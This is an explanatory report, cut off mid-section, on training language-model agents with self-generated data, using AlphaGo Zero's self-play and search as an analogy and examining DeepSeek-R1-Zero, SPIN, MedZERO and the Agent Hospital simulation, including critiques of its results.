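# Training language-model agents in simulated environments on self-generated data: the AlphaGo Zero analogy and its limits

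## How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that acts in several steps and sees the result of each step before taking the next. It might run a piece of code and read the error message, or order a blood test for a simulated patient. Since 2024 researchers have tried to train such agents without worked examples from people. They place the agent in a simulated environment, which is software that stands in for the world and returns observations and outcomes when the agent acts. They then train the agent on self-generated data, which consists of the tasks, attempts and answers that the system produces during training. The usual precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind presented in October 2017, which became the strongest Go player of its day without learning from human games.

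AlphaGo Zero and the language-model agents in this report both use reinforcement learning. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, explains that a supervised learner gets the desired output with each input, while a reinforcement learner gets only a reward for good performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a board game to explain the other terms. The position is the state. A legal move is an action, and the rules determine which state follows. The reward is a number that measures how good the attempt was, and it comes at the end of the game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw where the game allows one. The policy is the rule that picks the next action. A neural network supplies the policy in AlphaGo Zero, and in a language-model agent the policy is the model with its prompt and memory. A value function estimates the final reward from any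 state.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has roughly 250 moves to choose from at each turn, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no computer can work through every continuation. The only reward is a win or loss after some two hundred moves, which doesn't show which moves were good.

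DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, learned to imitate human experts' moves from 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. The following year the same team published *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* in *Nature*, describing AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games.

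### The network and the search

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network is a large formula whose parameters change during training. Its input is the position s, which consists of the stones of both colours over the last eight moves and the colour to play. It outputs a list of probabilities p, one for each possible move, as a first guess at how good the moves are. It also outputs a number v, between −1 and +1, which estimates the outcome for the player to move. The parameters start at random values, so at first p and v carry no information about Go.

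The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, looks ahead from the current position before every move. It builds a tree in which the branches are moves and the nodes are the positions they lead to. AlphaGo Zero makes 1,600 passes through this tree, known as simulations, for each move it plays. A simulation starts at the current position and at every node follows the move a with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

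N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from position s, and the sum runs over all moves b from that position. Q(s,a) is the average value those simulations found after the move, P(s,a) is the probability the network gives it, and c is a constant. A high average value therefore raises a move's score. The move also gets a bonus, which is larger when the network gives it a higher probability and shrinks each time the search visits it.

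When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. Its p supplies the starting probabilities for the moves from there, and its v is used to update the average and count of every move on the path back up the tree. The sign of v flips at each level, since what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the game is already over at that point, the search uses the exact result from the rules instead of v. Older Go programs judged a position by playing fast random games from it to the end. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the program, lists the removal of these random games among its simplifications.

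After 1,600 simulations, the visit counts are a better guide to which moves are good than p was. The search gives fewer visits to moves that looked attractive but run into a strong reply, and more to moves that the network underrated. Dividing each count by the total gives a new set of probabilities, π. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats the search as a policy improvement operator because it turns the policy p into a stronger policy, π.

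### Training on its own games

Self-play is training in which the learner's opponent is a copy, or an earlier version, of itself. AlphaGo Zero took both sides of every game, ran a new search before each move and picked the move according to π. A game ended when both sides passed. The program then counted the board by a fixed procedure and recorded z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position in the game became a training example with three entries, (s, π, z), and training adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

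(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. The term −πᵀ log p is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The last term, the regularisation, is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant λ. It keeps the parameters from growing large and the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

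The value v therefore learns from game results, while p learns from the search. This lets the program learn despite the sparse reward, because the result supplies only one bit per game, but π supplies a full set of target probabilities at every move. Results still affect p indirectly, since they train v, which guides the next searches, and those searches produce the next π.

Each iteration consisted of 25,000 games, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs. The network then trained on positions drawn at random from the games of the last few iterations. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the new network then played the best one so far and replaced it only if it won by a margin of 55%. The best player generated all further games, so the program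 always faced an opponent of its own strength.

For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, AlphaGo Zero sampled moves in proportion to how often its search had visited them. After that, it played the most visited move. Always playing the most visited move would have repeated the same game, and the network would have learned very little. AlphaGo Zero also mixed random noise into the move probabilities at the root of each search, which gave every legal move some chance of being explored.

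### One position in numbers

Suppose that a position has only three legal moves, A, B and C. (The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic short.) The network computes p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and v = 0.10, so A looks best and the game looks slightly better than even. Let c be 5. After 100 simulations the search has visited A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times, and has found average values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. The square root of 100 is 10, and the scores for the next simulation are:

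- A: 0.10 + 5 × 0.60 × 10 / 61 = 0.59
- B: 0.20 + 5 × 0.30 × 10 / 31 = 0.68
- C: 0.10 + 5 × 0.10 × 10 / 11 = 0.55

The simulation goes down B. As the search looks deeper below A, it finds a strong reply, and A's average falls to −0.05. B's average rises to 0.30 and C's to 0.15. After all 1,600 simulations, A has 300 visits, B has 1,200 and C has 100. If we put these values back into the formula, all three moves score about 0.35. The search divides its effort by keeping the scores balanced, so a move with a poor average still gets an occasional visit because its bonus makes up the difference.

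Dividing the counts by 1,600 gives π = (0.19, 0.75, 0.06). The program plays B and wins many moves later, so z = +1. The value part of the loss is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The policy part is −(0.19 ln 0.60 + 0.75 ln 0.30 + 0.06 ln 0.10), or about 1.14. It would fall to its minimum of 0.70 if p matched π exactly.

The network derives p from one raw score per move, and the slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is simply p − π. Here that is 0.41 for A, −0.45 for B and 0.04 for C. Training moves each score against its slope, so A goes down and B goes up. With a step size of 0.1, and regularisation left aside, one update does this:

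| Move | p before | Average value Q | Visits | π | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.05 | 300 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The same step raises v from 0.10 to 0.28. If the program had lost the game, v would have dropped to −0.12, but p would have changed in the same way because the policy part of the loss does not include z. In the real program, all positions share the parameters being updated, so the step also shifts p and v wherever the network responds to similar patterns. Later searches then start with more weight on moves like B, so they need fewer simulations to rediscover those moves and can use more to explore the positions that follow.

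### What it achieved, with and without the search

By Lyre's account, AlphaGo Zero took three days and 4.9 million games to reach the strength of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Lee Sedol. That is about 200 iterations of 25,000 games each, and more than a trillion simulations at 1,600 per move and about 200 moves per game. Silver and Hassabis report that the three-day version then beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. After 40 days of training, it also outperformed AlphaGo Master, which had defeated Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

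The *Nature* paper gives the fully trained program an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, playing from p with no lookahead, reached 3,055. More than 2,000 points therefore depended on search during play, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone was rated slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui, which DeepMind rates at around 3,100.

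KataGo, a later Go program, shows much the same pattern. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that one of its networks has a rating of about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move add roughly 325 points, and 512 simulations bring the rating to 4,500, over 600 points above the top human. The upper figures are rough because they extrapolate from games that KataGo's networks played among themselves, but more search almost certainly makes the program stronger.

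*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a similar test of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. The trained program first played 1,000 matches against an oracle opponent, across five random seeds, and reached optimal performance. When the experimenters made it pick moves from its network alone, without search, performance dropped considerably. The paper's explanation is that, with search, the network only has to be good enough for many simulations to average out its mistakes. On this evidence, the loop improves the network a great deal, from random moves to something like professional play, but superhuman play comes from the network and the search together.

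### What people supplied

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but its designers gave it a good deal of human knowledge, so the title of the *Nature* paper, "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", is a slight overstatement.

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go. The program used them to work out the position after each move, determine when a game was over and score the final board. It scored games with the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version of Go scoring that a computer can apply without judging which stones are still alive. DeepMind also built in the symmetries of the board. Rotated and mirrored versions of a Go position are equivalent, so the team used eight equivalent versions of each position in training, and the search rotated or mirrored positions at random before the network evaluated them.

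Humans also designed the network. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of a grid. Silver and colleagues explain that this suits Go well because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on which points are adjacent. According to Plaat, merging the policy and value networks into one added 600 Elo points, and a layout with shortcut connections between layers added over 600. The AlphaGo Zero team also automatically tuned the search settings for Go.

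AlphaGo Zero's designers left out advice on how to play. Plaat notes that the network's input contained no count of liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones, which the group needs to survive). The designers even removed the basic rule of thumb against filling in one's own safe points, which most Go programs had relied on.

Some of these contributions were dispensable. AlphaZero kept the scoring but dropped the symmetries and the 55% test, and it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaZero trained on 21 million games, generated on 5,000 specialised chips. Still, the result suggests that the symmetries saved computation but were not essential to the method.

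### The analogy as an argument

Silver and Hassabis were already looking past Go in 2017. They hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", such as protein folding or the search for new materials. Carrying the idea over to language-model agents is an argument by analogy, and it is easier to judge once its premises are on the table. AlphaGo Zero met five conditions:

1. It had an exact simulator. For any position and any move, the rules give the next position, so the program can try a line of play, take it back and try another. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search guided by neural networks, classes AlphaZero as model-based for this reason: its search needs a model of the environment to run on.
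2. It had an exact and free verdict. The rules decide who won each game, without error and at almost no cost, however many million games there are.
3. It had a matched opponent. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, and a champion who plays only beginners wins every game, and neither result carries much information. Self-play kept the two sides level from the first random game to the last.
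4. It had a search that finds better moves than the network alone. Without the gap between p and π, the policy part of the loss would have nothing to teach.
5. Its training world was identical to its test world. The board and the rules in a match are those of training, and only the opponent is new, though later work on self-trained Go programs found flaws that a new opponent can exploit.

Under these conditions, AlphaGo Zero went from random play to well beyond the best human players. The argument is that language-model agents could also pass human level without human data if they met the same conditions.

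AlphaGo Zero could be expected to keep improving past human level because its training target is the output of its own search, which improves whenever the network does. A program trained to imitate expert games has nothing further to copy once it matches the experts' moves.

AlphaZero is good evidence that AlphaGo Zero's success did not come from something peculiar to Go. Chess lacks the symmetries of Go, its pieces act across the whole board, and many of its games are drawn, yet the same algorithm lost none of 100 games to Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it lost eight of 100 to the champion program Elmo. Go, chess and shogi share roughly the properties listed above. AlphaProof, DeepMind's later system for mathematics, applied a related method to proofs that a computer can check.

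But these cases do not show which of the five conditions a learner could do without, because the three board games satisfy all of them. The one partial exception is MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that planned ahead with a learned model of the game, so its search did not need an exact simulator. However, its training games still ran on the true rules, which also determined who had won.

The conditions also depend on one another, and the search depends on the others most. It uses the simulator to look ahead and favors positions with a high v, which is only as good as the scores used to train it. If the scoring procedure overrated a certain kind of position, the network would learn the inflated value, and the 1,600 simulations per move would favor moves that led to such positions. Training on π would then make the network steer toward them sooner. More self-play would make this worse, since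 the same faulty procedure would score every new game.

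## What counts as learning without human labels

Several language-model systems have borrowed the "Zero" in AlphaGo Zero's name, but they do not all leave out the same thing. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. Most of the language-model systems start from a network already trained on a large part of the internet, and they usually leave out some kind of human label.

A human label is a correct answer or rating that a person attached to a particular training example. The expert moves that the first AlphaGo learned to imitate were human labels. A doctor's diagnosis on a patient record is a label too, and so is a rater's verdict that one chatbot reply is better than another. Human knowledge also enters training by other routes:

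- Pretraining text is the mass of web pages, books and code on which a language model first learns to predict the next word.
- A domain knowledge base, such as a medical encyclopedia, states general facts but gives no answers to individual training examples.
- Seed tasks are problems that people write to get a task generator started.
- Prompts tell the model what role to play and what form its answer should take.
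- A verifier is a program that checks answers against something other than the model's opinion. People write it once, and it can then check any number of answers that nobody has looked at.
- Hand-picked examples are a few model answers that developers put in a prompt, or train on first to set a style. Any that include a person's answer carry a human label, though there may be only a handful.

Surveys differ on what counts as learning without human labels. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the training loop run without ongoing human annotation. It allows outside verifiers, teacher models and reward models, which are trained to score answers. A loop therefore qualifies even if its reward model learned from thousands of human ratings. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "zero-data" only for self-play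 that starts from nothing but a base model, meaning a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. Neither definition rules out the use of text in pretraining.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model for mathematics, coding and science problems, in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company started with its V3 base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions. The "Zero" refers to this omission.

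For each training question, the model writes 16 attempts. A program compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code on test cases, and gives a reward for a correct result. A smaller program checks that the reasoning and the answer are in the required format. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the other 15:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

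Here r is the attempt's reward and A is its advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the model. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

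Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often, although this stage of training contained no examples of either.

Guo and colleagues claim only that their method removes the need for human-labelled reasoning. It still uses reference answers, and for exam and competition problems these are human labels. DeepSeek's training data also included puzzles produced by software, so not every reference answer came from a person. The training figures imply a set of about 208,000 questions and 5.3 million attempts at answering them.

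A reference answer constrains the model much less than an expert's move constrained the first AlphaGo. It specifies the final answer but not the reasoning, so the model can earn the reward with a solution that nobody has written down.

### What "Zero" leaves out

*Agent Hospital* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated hospital where doctor agents learn from generated patients through a method called MedAgent-Zero. Absolute Zero (2025) trains a model on coding tasks that the model writes itself. In R-Zero (2025), one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another answers them.

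| Human input | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Agent Hospital | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | Base language model | Ready-made language models | Pretrained language model | Base language model |
| Domain knowledge base | None | None | Medical knowledge bases | None | None |
| Tasks | Its own games | Collected questions, many from exams and contests | Patients generated from medical knowledge | Its own, starting from one trivial program | Its own |
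| Prompts | None | A short template | Roles and instructions | Instructions for three types of coding task | Instructions for writing and solving questions |
| Source of the verdict | Rules of Go | Reference answers and test cases | The generated patient's record | Running the code | Majority vote of the model's own answers |
| Human labels | None | Final answers | None, by its designers' account | None | None |
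| What "Zero" leaves out | Human games | Worked solutions before reinforcement learning | Manually labelled cases | Outside tasks and answers | Outside tasks and answers |

Of the four language-model systems, DeepSeek-R1-Zero leaves out the least, since people supplied both its questions and many of its answers.

The entry for Agent Hospital's labels is disputable. Li and colleagues report that their doctor agents improve "without manually labeled data", but according to *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), making the patient records involved manual verification. This verification counts as human labeling if someone approved each record before the agents learned from it, because each approval rated a particular example. It doesn't count if people only inspected samples to see whether the generator worked.

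### Hard cases

Suppose a textbook states that a disease causes fever and a dry cough. A program reads the sentence, generates 10,000 simulated patients with those symptoms, and records the disease as the correct diagnosis for each. These diagnoses are not human labels, because nobody looked at any of the patients. If the program instead copies an exercise and its answer from the book, the answer is a human label, because the textbook's author attached it to that exercise.

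The difference mostly affects how much human work the labels require. One textbook sentence can label any number of cases, while the answer to an exercise labels only that exercise. The difference has much less effect on whether the labels are correct, because if the textbook is wrong about the disease, all 10,000 diagnoses are wrong too.

Test cases for code can be harder to classify. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint version of Guo and colleagues' paper, describes how the company prepared 7,655 programming-contest problems for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. A language model wrote programs that generated the tests. The team used correct contest submissions for the same problems to remove invalid tests, and incorrect submissions to select tests that exposed errors. Where people wrote the submissions, this filtering comes closer to human labelling than the textbook program does.

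A training loop can be free of human labels even if it begins with a model that learned from human writing, because the term describes only what happens inside the loop. But such a loop resembles AlphaGo Zero less than the shared name implies. Predicting the next word of a human text is much like predicting the next move of a human game, a kind of training that AlphaGo Zero dropped. Pretraining text also contains many solved exercises and answered questions. None of the four language-model systems in the table starts from zero by AlphaGo Zero's standard.

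*MedZERO* (2026), a system for medical questions, combines several of these cases. One model writes multiple-choice questions, a second model answers them, and the most common answer counts as correct. *MedZERO* states that training requires no human-annotated data, which is true under the definition above. But both models start as pretrained base models, and the second can search the web and consult a medical knowledge graph (a database of linked facts).

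Much of the system's lead seems to come from this access to human knowledge. The larger version averages 53.6% over six test scores, while the next-best self-trained system averages 43.7%. On MedBrowseComp, which tests finding medical facts online, the two systems score 46% and 4%. On the other five, they average 54.5% and 51.6%.

### SPIN and the ceiling in its objective

In January 2024, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, published self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), an early attempt to apply self-play to language models. It needs no new human labels, but its objective trains the model to match the existing ones.

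The method starts with a set of prompts and human answers. In each round, the model from the previous round writes its own answer to every prompt. The new model then trains to favour the human answer y over the old model's answer y′, by reducing the average of this loss:

log(1 + exp(−λ [log(p(y)/p_old(y)) − log(p(y′)/p_old(y′))]))

Here p is the probability the new model gives an answer, p_old is the probability the old model gave it, and λ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the new model makes the human answer more likely than before and the old model's answer less likely. In the next round, the new model becomes the opponent.

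Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and people give A 70% of the time and B 30%. The old model gives each half the time. Then 35% of the training pairs set a human A against a model B, and 15% set a human B against a model A, so the model shifts toward A. The remaining pairs contain the same answer twice and have no effect. Once the model also gives A 70% of the time, each kind of mixed pair makes up 21% of the total, and their effects cancel. If B is a mistake, the model will keep making it as often as people do. A verifier that rewarded only A would keep pushing the model toward A past 70%.

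SPIN therefore has AlphaGo Zero's matched opponent but not its independent verdict. The rules of Go decide who wins, however humans play, while a SPIN model "wins" by answering as the humans in the data did. The SPIN team acknowledged that fixed human data puts a ceiling on the method. Their experiments still left room below it: a model with seven billion parameters improved from 58.14 to 63.16 on an average of six benchmarks. (ChatGPT had in fact written the "human" answers in those experiments, so the ceiling was another model's behaviour.)

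### The case that human data caps ability

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman across many important subjects. Their reason is that new theorems and scientific discoveries are not yet in any human data. They also expect the useful supply of high-quality human data to run out soon, if it hasn't already.

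Silver and Sutton's second objection is to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates a proposed action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. They want grounded rewards instead, which come from the environment after the agent acts. A health assistant might use resting heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials might use measured strength. They add that an agent trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and that people got past Newton by testing their ideas against the world.

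Grounded rewards can still come from people. In one of Silver and Sutton's examples, a person reports whether a cake was tasty. That report is a human label because it rates a particular attempt, but the agent can still find a recipe that no cook would have predicted to work. The diagnoses generated from a textbook are not human labels, yet a doctor agent scored against them is penalised whenever it is right and the book is wrong. The absence of human labels is therefore a poor guide to whether a system can go beyond human knowledge. It matters more whether the reward depends on what people already believe.

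DeepMind's AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example, also began with human data. It first trained on about 100,000 proofs by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This supports their claim about rewards, but it doesn't show that a learner could have succeeded without the human proofs.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, published by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the company's planned "superlearner" with the words "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is supposed to discover everything from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round Europe had seen.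 The plan is still largely unproven, since the company had no product as of June, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Sutton has also cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience. However, he does not advocate self-generated training data in general. He and his cofounder call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

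### The case that language needs a human start

The opposing argument is that a learner can only reinforce what it sometimes does. In Go, two players who move at random still finish the game, and one of them wins, so even the first game provides some information. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the chance of producing one particular 20-token answer at random is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Even if many wordings were acceptable, a language model that started from random parameters would almost never earn a reward for a correct proof or diagnosis. Under GRPO, every group of 16 attempts would fail, so the model's parameters would not change.

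Pretraining on human text removes this obstacle. DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems before reinforcement learning began. If every problem had that success rate, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one correct answer, though the true share is lower because success rates vary between problems. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the pretraining text contained so much worked reasoning that the base model could produce "plausible solution candidates", and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. Silver and Sutton themselves write that strong priors from human data "reduced the reliance on exploration".

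Starting from human data could also limit a model by keeping it to human ways of reasoning. Guo and colleagues skipped the worked solutions because they suspected this. Their later model, DeepSeek-R1, was first trained on thousands of examples in a conversational, human style, then with reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning. It scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%), but lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on a test of graduate-level science (71.5% against 75.8%).

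These results only weakly support the suspicion. The two models differed in other ways, including a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance in the team's tests. Both also started from the same base model, so we can't use the comparison to measure any harm from pretraining itself.

I think the case for starting with human text is stronger for today's language-model agents, and most of Silver and Sutton's argument is compatible with it. A system can start with human text and still learn from rewards that don't depend on human opinion, as AlphaProof did. The disagreement is over Ineffable's plan to drop pretraining. That plan requires an environment rich enough for an agent to learn general knowledge, but where a beginner acting at random still earns useful rewards, as it does in Go.

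## Agent Hospital, where doctor agents learn from generated patients

Language models play the patients, nurses and doctors in Agent Hospital. Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research in Beijing published the first version of their paper in May 2024 and a much larger third version in January 2025. They compare their learning method, MedAgent-Zero, with AlphaGo Zero. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, calls practice in simulated clinics the most advanced way to train such agents and gives Agent Hospital as its first example.

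The first version covered eight respiratory diseases. The third covers 339 diseases in 32 departments, with 42 doctor agents and four nurse agents. Doctors see patients in 21 of the departments, such as cardiology. The other 11, such as anatomy and pharmacology, have no patients, so their doctors learn only by reading. The team chose the departments by having GPT-4 sort the test questions of MedQA, a medical exam, by specialty. The team later tested the doctors on MedQA too, so the hospital's coverage was fitted to the exam, although this gave the doctors no answers.

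### A patient built from the disease

A real doctor sees the symptoms first and has to work out the disease. Agent Hospital generates its patients in the opposite order. One of them, Kenneth Morgan, has shingles (herpes zoster), a painful rash that the chickenpox virus causes when it becomes active again years later. The program builds his record in five steps:

1. It chooses the disease, shingles.
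2. A language model writes his basic details. According to the medical knowledge base, shingles is more common after the age of 50, so the model makes him 55.
3. The model writes a medical history that fits the disease. Morgan has had chickenpox.
4. It lists his symptoms, which are blisters, pain, a rash and redness.
5. It writes his test reports. The prompt for this step contains the disease, its severity, the symptoms and the reference standards for each test, and asks for varied, realistic results that do not name the disease. Morgan's reports show antibodies to the varicella-zoster virus in his blood and the virus itself in his blister fluid.

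A quality-control agent then checks the record against the knowledge base. The disease facts came from a textbook on infectious diseases in the first version and from Baidu Health Encyclopedia, a Chinese reference site, in the third.

The simulator hides Morgan's disease from the doctor agent and keeps it as the correct answer, so nobody has to diagnose Morgan first. The team can generate any number of patients this way and choose the mix of ages, sexes, countries and diseases.

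Morgan then falls ill, sees a triage nurse, registers, consults a dermatologist, has his tests, gets a diagnosis, collects his medicine and goes home to recover. The doctor agent decides which test to order, which disease to diagnose and which treatment plan to recommend. In the first version, it chose from 16 tests, eight diseases and three treatment levels. The third version still offers a list of candidates, but the agent can propose something else if none fits. A patient who doesn't recover comes back and complains, but the agent learns by comparing its decisions with the correct ones in the record.

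### Learning from stored cases and rules

The doctor agents run on commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whose weights, the parameters that training normally adjusts, never change. A doctor agent saves everything it learns in two stores of text.

When the agent answers correctly, the program saves the patient's description and the answer in the case base. After a wrong answer, the agent sees the true answer next to its own and writes a rule for avoiding the mistake. It then tries the same patient again with the rule in its prompt. The program saves the rule in the experience base only if the new answer is correct.

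For each new patient, the program searches both stores. It converts the patient's description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for stored descriptions with similar embeddings. It adds the closest cases and rules to the prompt after checking whether each rule is likely to help.

Morgan's dermatologist retrieves the cases of two men in their early fifties with shingles and a 37-year-old woman with chickenpox. It also retrieves three rules. One is that the risk of shingles rises with age, and another is that people who have had chickenpox are more likely to develop shingles. The third, which comes from an earlier patient whose shingles an agent mistook for chickenpox, is to pay attention to "distinguishing features such as viral infections like VZV". With these cases and rules in its prompt, the agent correctly diagnoses shingles.

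The third rule is medically unsound. The varicella-zoster virus (VZV) causes both diseases, so detecting it doesn't distinguish them. Doctors look mainly at the rash, which in shingles usually forms a band on one side of the body. But a rule like this could easily pass the retest, because it names both the wrong answer and the right one, and the agent applies it to the same patient it just misdiagnosed. The appendix to the third version describes a broader check, in which a rule must also give correct answers to questions drawn from medical documents. That should remove some of the rules that merely repeat an answer.

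Storing text has some advantages over changing weights. A human doctor can read a rule, correct it or delete it, and adding rules can't overwrite what the model learned in training. But a rule helps only when the program retrieves it, and only a limited number are useful at once. On MedQA, Li and colleagues got their best score, 92.22%, with three cases and four rules in the prompt. With six rules, the score fell to 91.28%. AlphaGo Zero didn't have these limits, because each update to its network affected every position with similar patterns.

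### Results on simulated patients

For each of the 21 clinical departments, the team generated 20,000 patients for practice and another 200 for testing. The table gives the doctor agents' accuracy on the test patients before and after practice, for all departments combined and for six individually.

| Department | Choice of test, before | Choice of test, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after |
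|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 66.14% | 98.76% | 76.98% | 95.31% |
| Cardiology | 52.5% | 96.0% | 68.0% | 93.5% |
| Dermatology | 55.5% | 94.5% | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Hematology | 88.5% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Immunology | 71.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| Psychiatry | 23.5% | 99.5% | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Urology | 59.0% | 100.0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |

Across all 4,200 test patients, wrong diagnoses fell from 967 to 197 and wrong choices of medical test fell from 1,422 to 52. These drops are far too large to be due to chance, so the agents certainly learned something.

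It is less clear how much of what the agents learned was medicine. Before practice, the psychiatry agent already diagnosed 78% of its patients correctly, but it chose an acceptable test for only 23.5%. In the first version, a choice counts as correct if it is on the simulator's list of suitable tests for the disease, and an agent that has seen thousands of records can learn that list without becoming a better psychiatrist. The practice and test patients also came from the same generator, so an agent that learned patterns specific to the generator would do well on both.

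Those habits can be far from medical practice. For example, one patient from the first version has had throat discomfort, a dry cough and a dry mouth for two weeks, and the recorded diagnosis is chronic bronchitis. The doctor agent gets this right with the help of a rule that records acute nasopharyngitis, a common cold, as the wrong answer in an earlier case. But doctors normally define chronic bronchitis as a cough with phlegm that lasts at least three months a year for two years in a row. Two weeks of dry cough can't support that diagnosis, but an agent that said so would have been marked wrong.

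Most of the improvement came early. In the respiratory department, where the team continued training to 50,000 patients, diagnostic accuracy started at about 66%, rose steeply over the first 10,000 patients and then climbed slowly. Accuracy on some individual diseases rose sharply. For rheumatic heart disease it went from 9% to 82%, but 1 and 9 correct answers out of 11 would give the same percentages, so the test probably included very few such patients.

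Accuracy in cardiology fell markedly between 12,000 and 14,000 patients before recovering. Li and colleagues suspect that some unhelpful rules had entered the store and that better ones later made up for them. This is plausible because the retest checks each rule separately, not whether the doctor as a whole has improved. AlphaGo Zero did check for overall improvement, by having each new network play the best one so far.

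The rate at which errors and rules accumulated in the respiratory department also changed slightly at around 30,000 patients. The team guesses that OpenAI had updated the model behind its service. If so, even the "frozen" part of the system changed during the experiment.

*OpenHospital* (2026) later found a similar improvement in another simulated hospital. Doctor agents that reflect on their experience raised the precision of their test orders from 45.05% to 61.31% over 22 batches of training.

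### Results on a medical exam

Li and colleagues used MedQA to test whether the skills carry over outside the simulation. Its test set has 1,273 four-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. The team calls this its real-world evaluation, but MedQA is a written exam, and each question already contains the findings a doctor would have to collect from a patient.

The first version used only 72 of the questions, which GPT-3.5 had picked out as relevant to respiratory disease. With GPT-4 as the base model, the doctor agent scored 93.06%. The next-best method, MedAgents, in which language models play several specialists who discuss the case, scored 91.67%. Tsinghua AIR's *AIR Creates a Virtual Hospital, Enabling AI Doctors to Self-Evolve* (2024) announced on this basis that the virtual doctor had surpassed the best existing methods.

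The difference is a single question, 67 correct answers against 66, and even that is hard to interpret because of how the experiment ended. The team compared scores after every 2,000 simulated patients and settled on 8,000 "as the performance is higher than all baselines". Stopping once a method is ahead almost guarantees that it finishes ahead, and here one lucky answer would have been enough to put it ahead.

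The third version used the whole test set, so its results are much more informative. The table converts the reported percentages into correct answers out of 1,273. Medprompt, a prompting method from Microsoft, was the strongest of the other methods.

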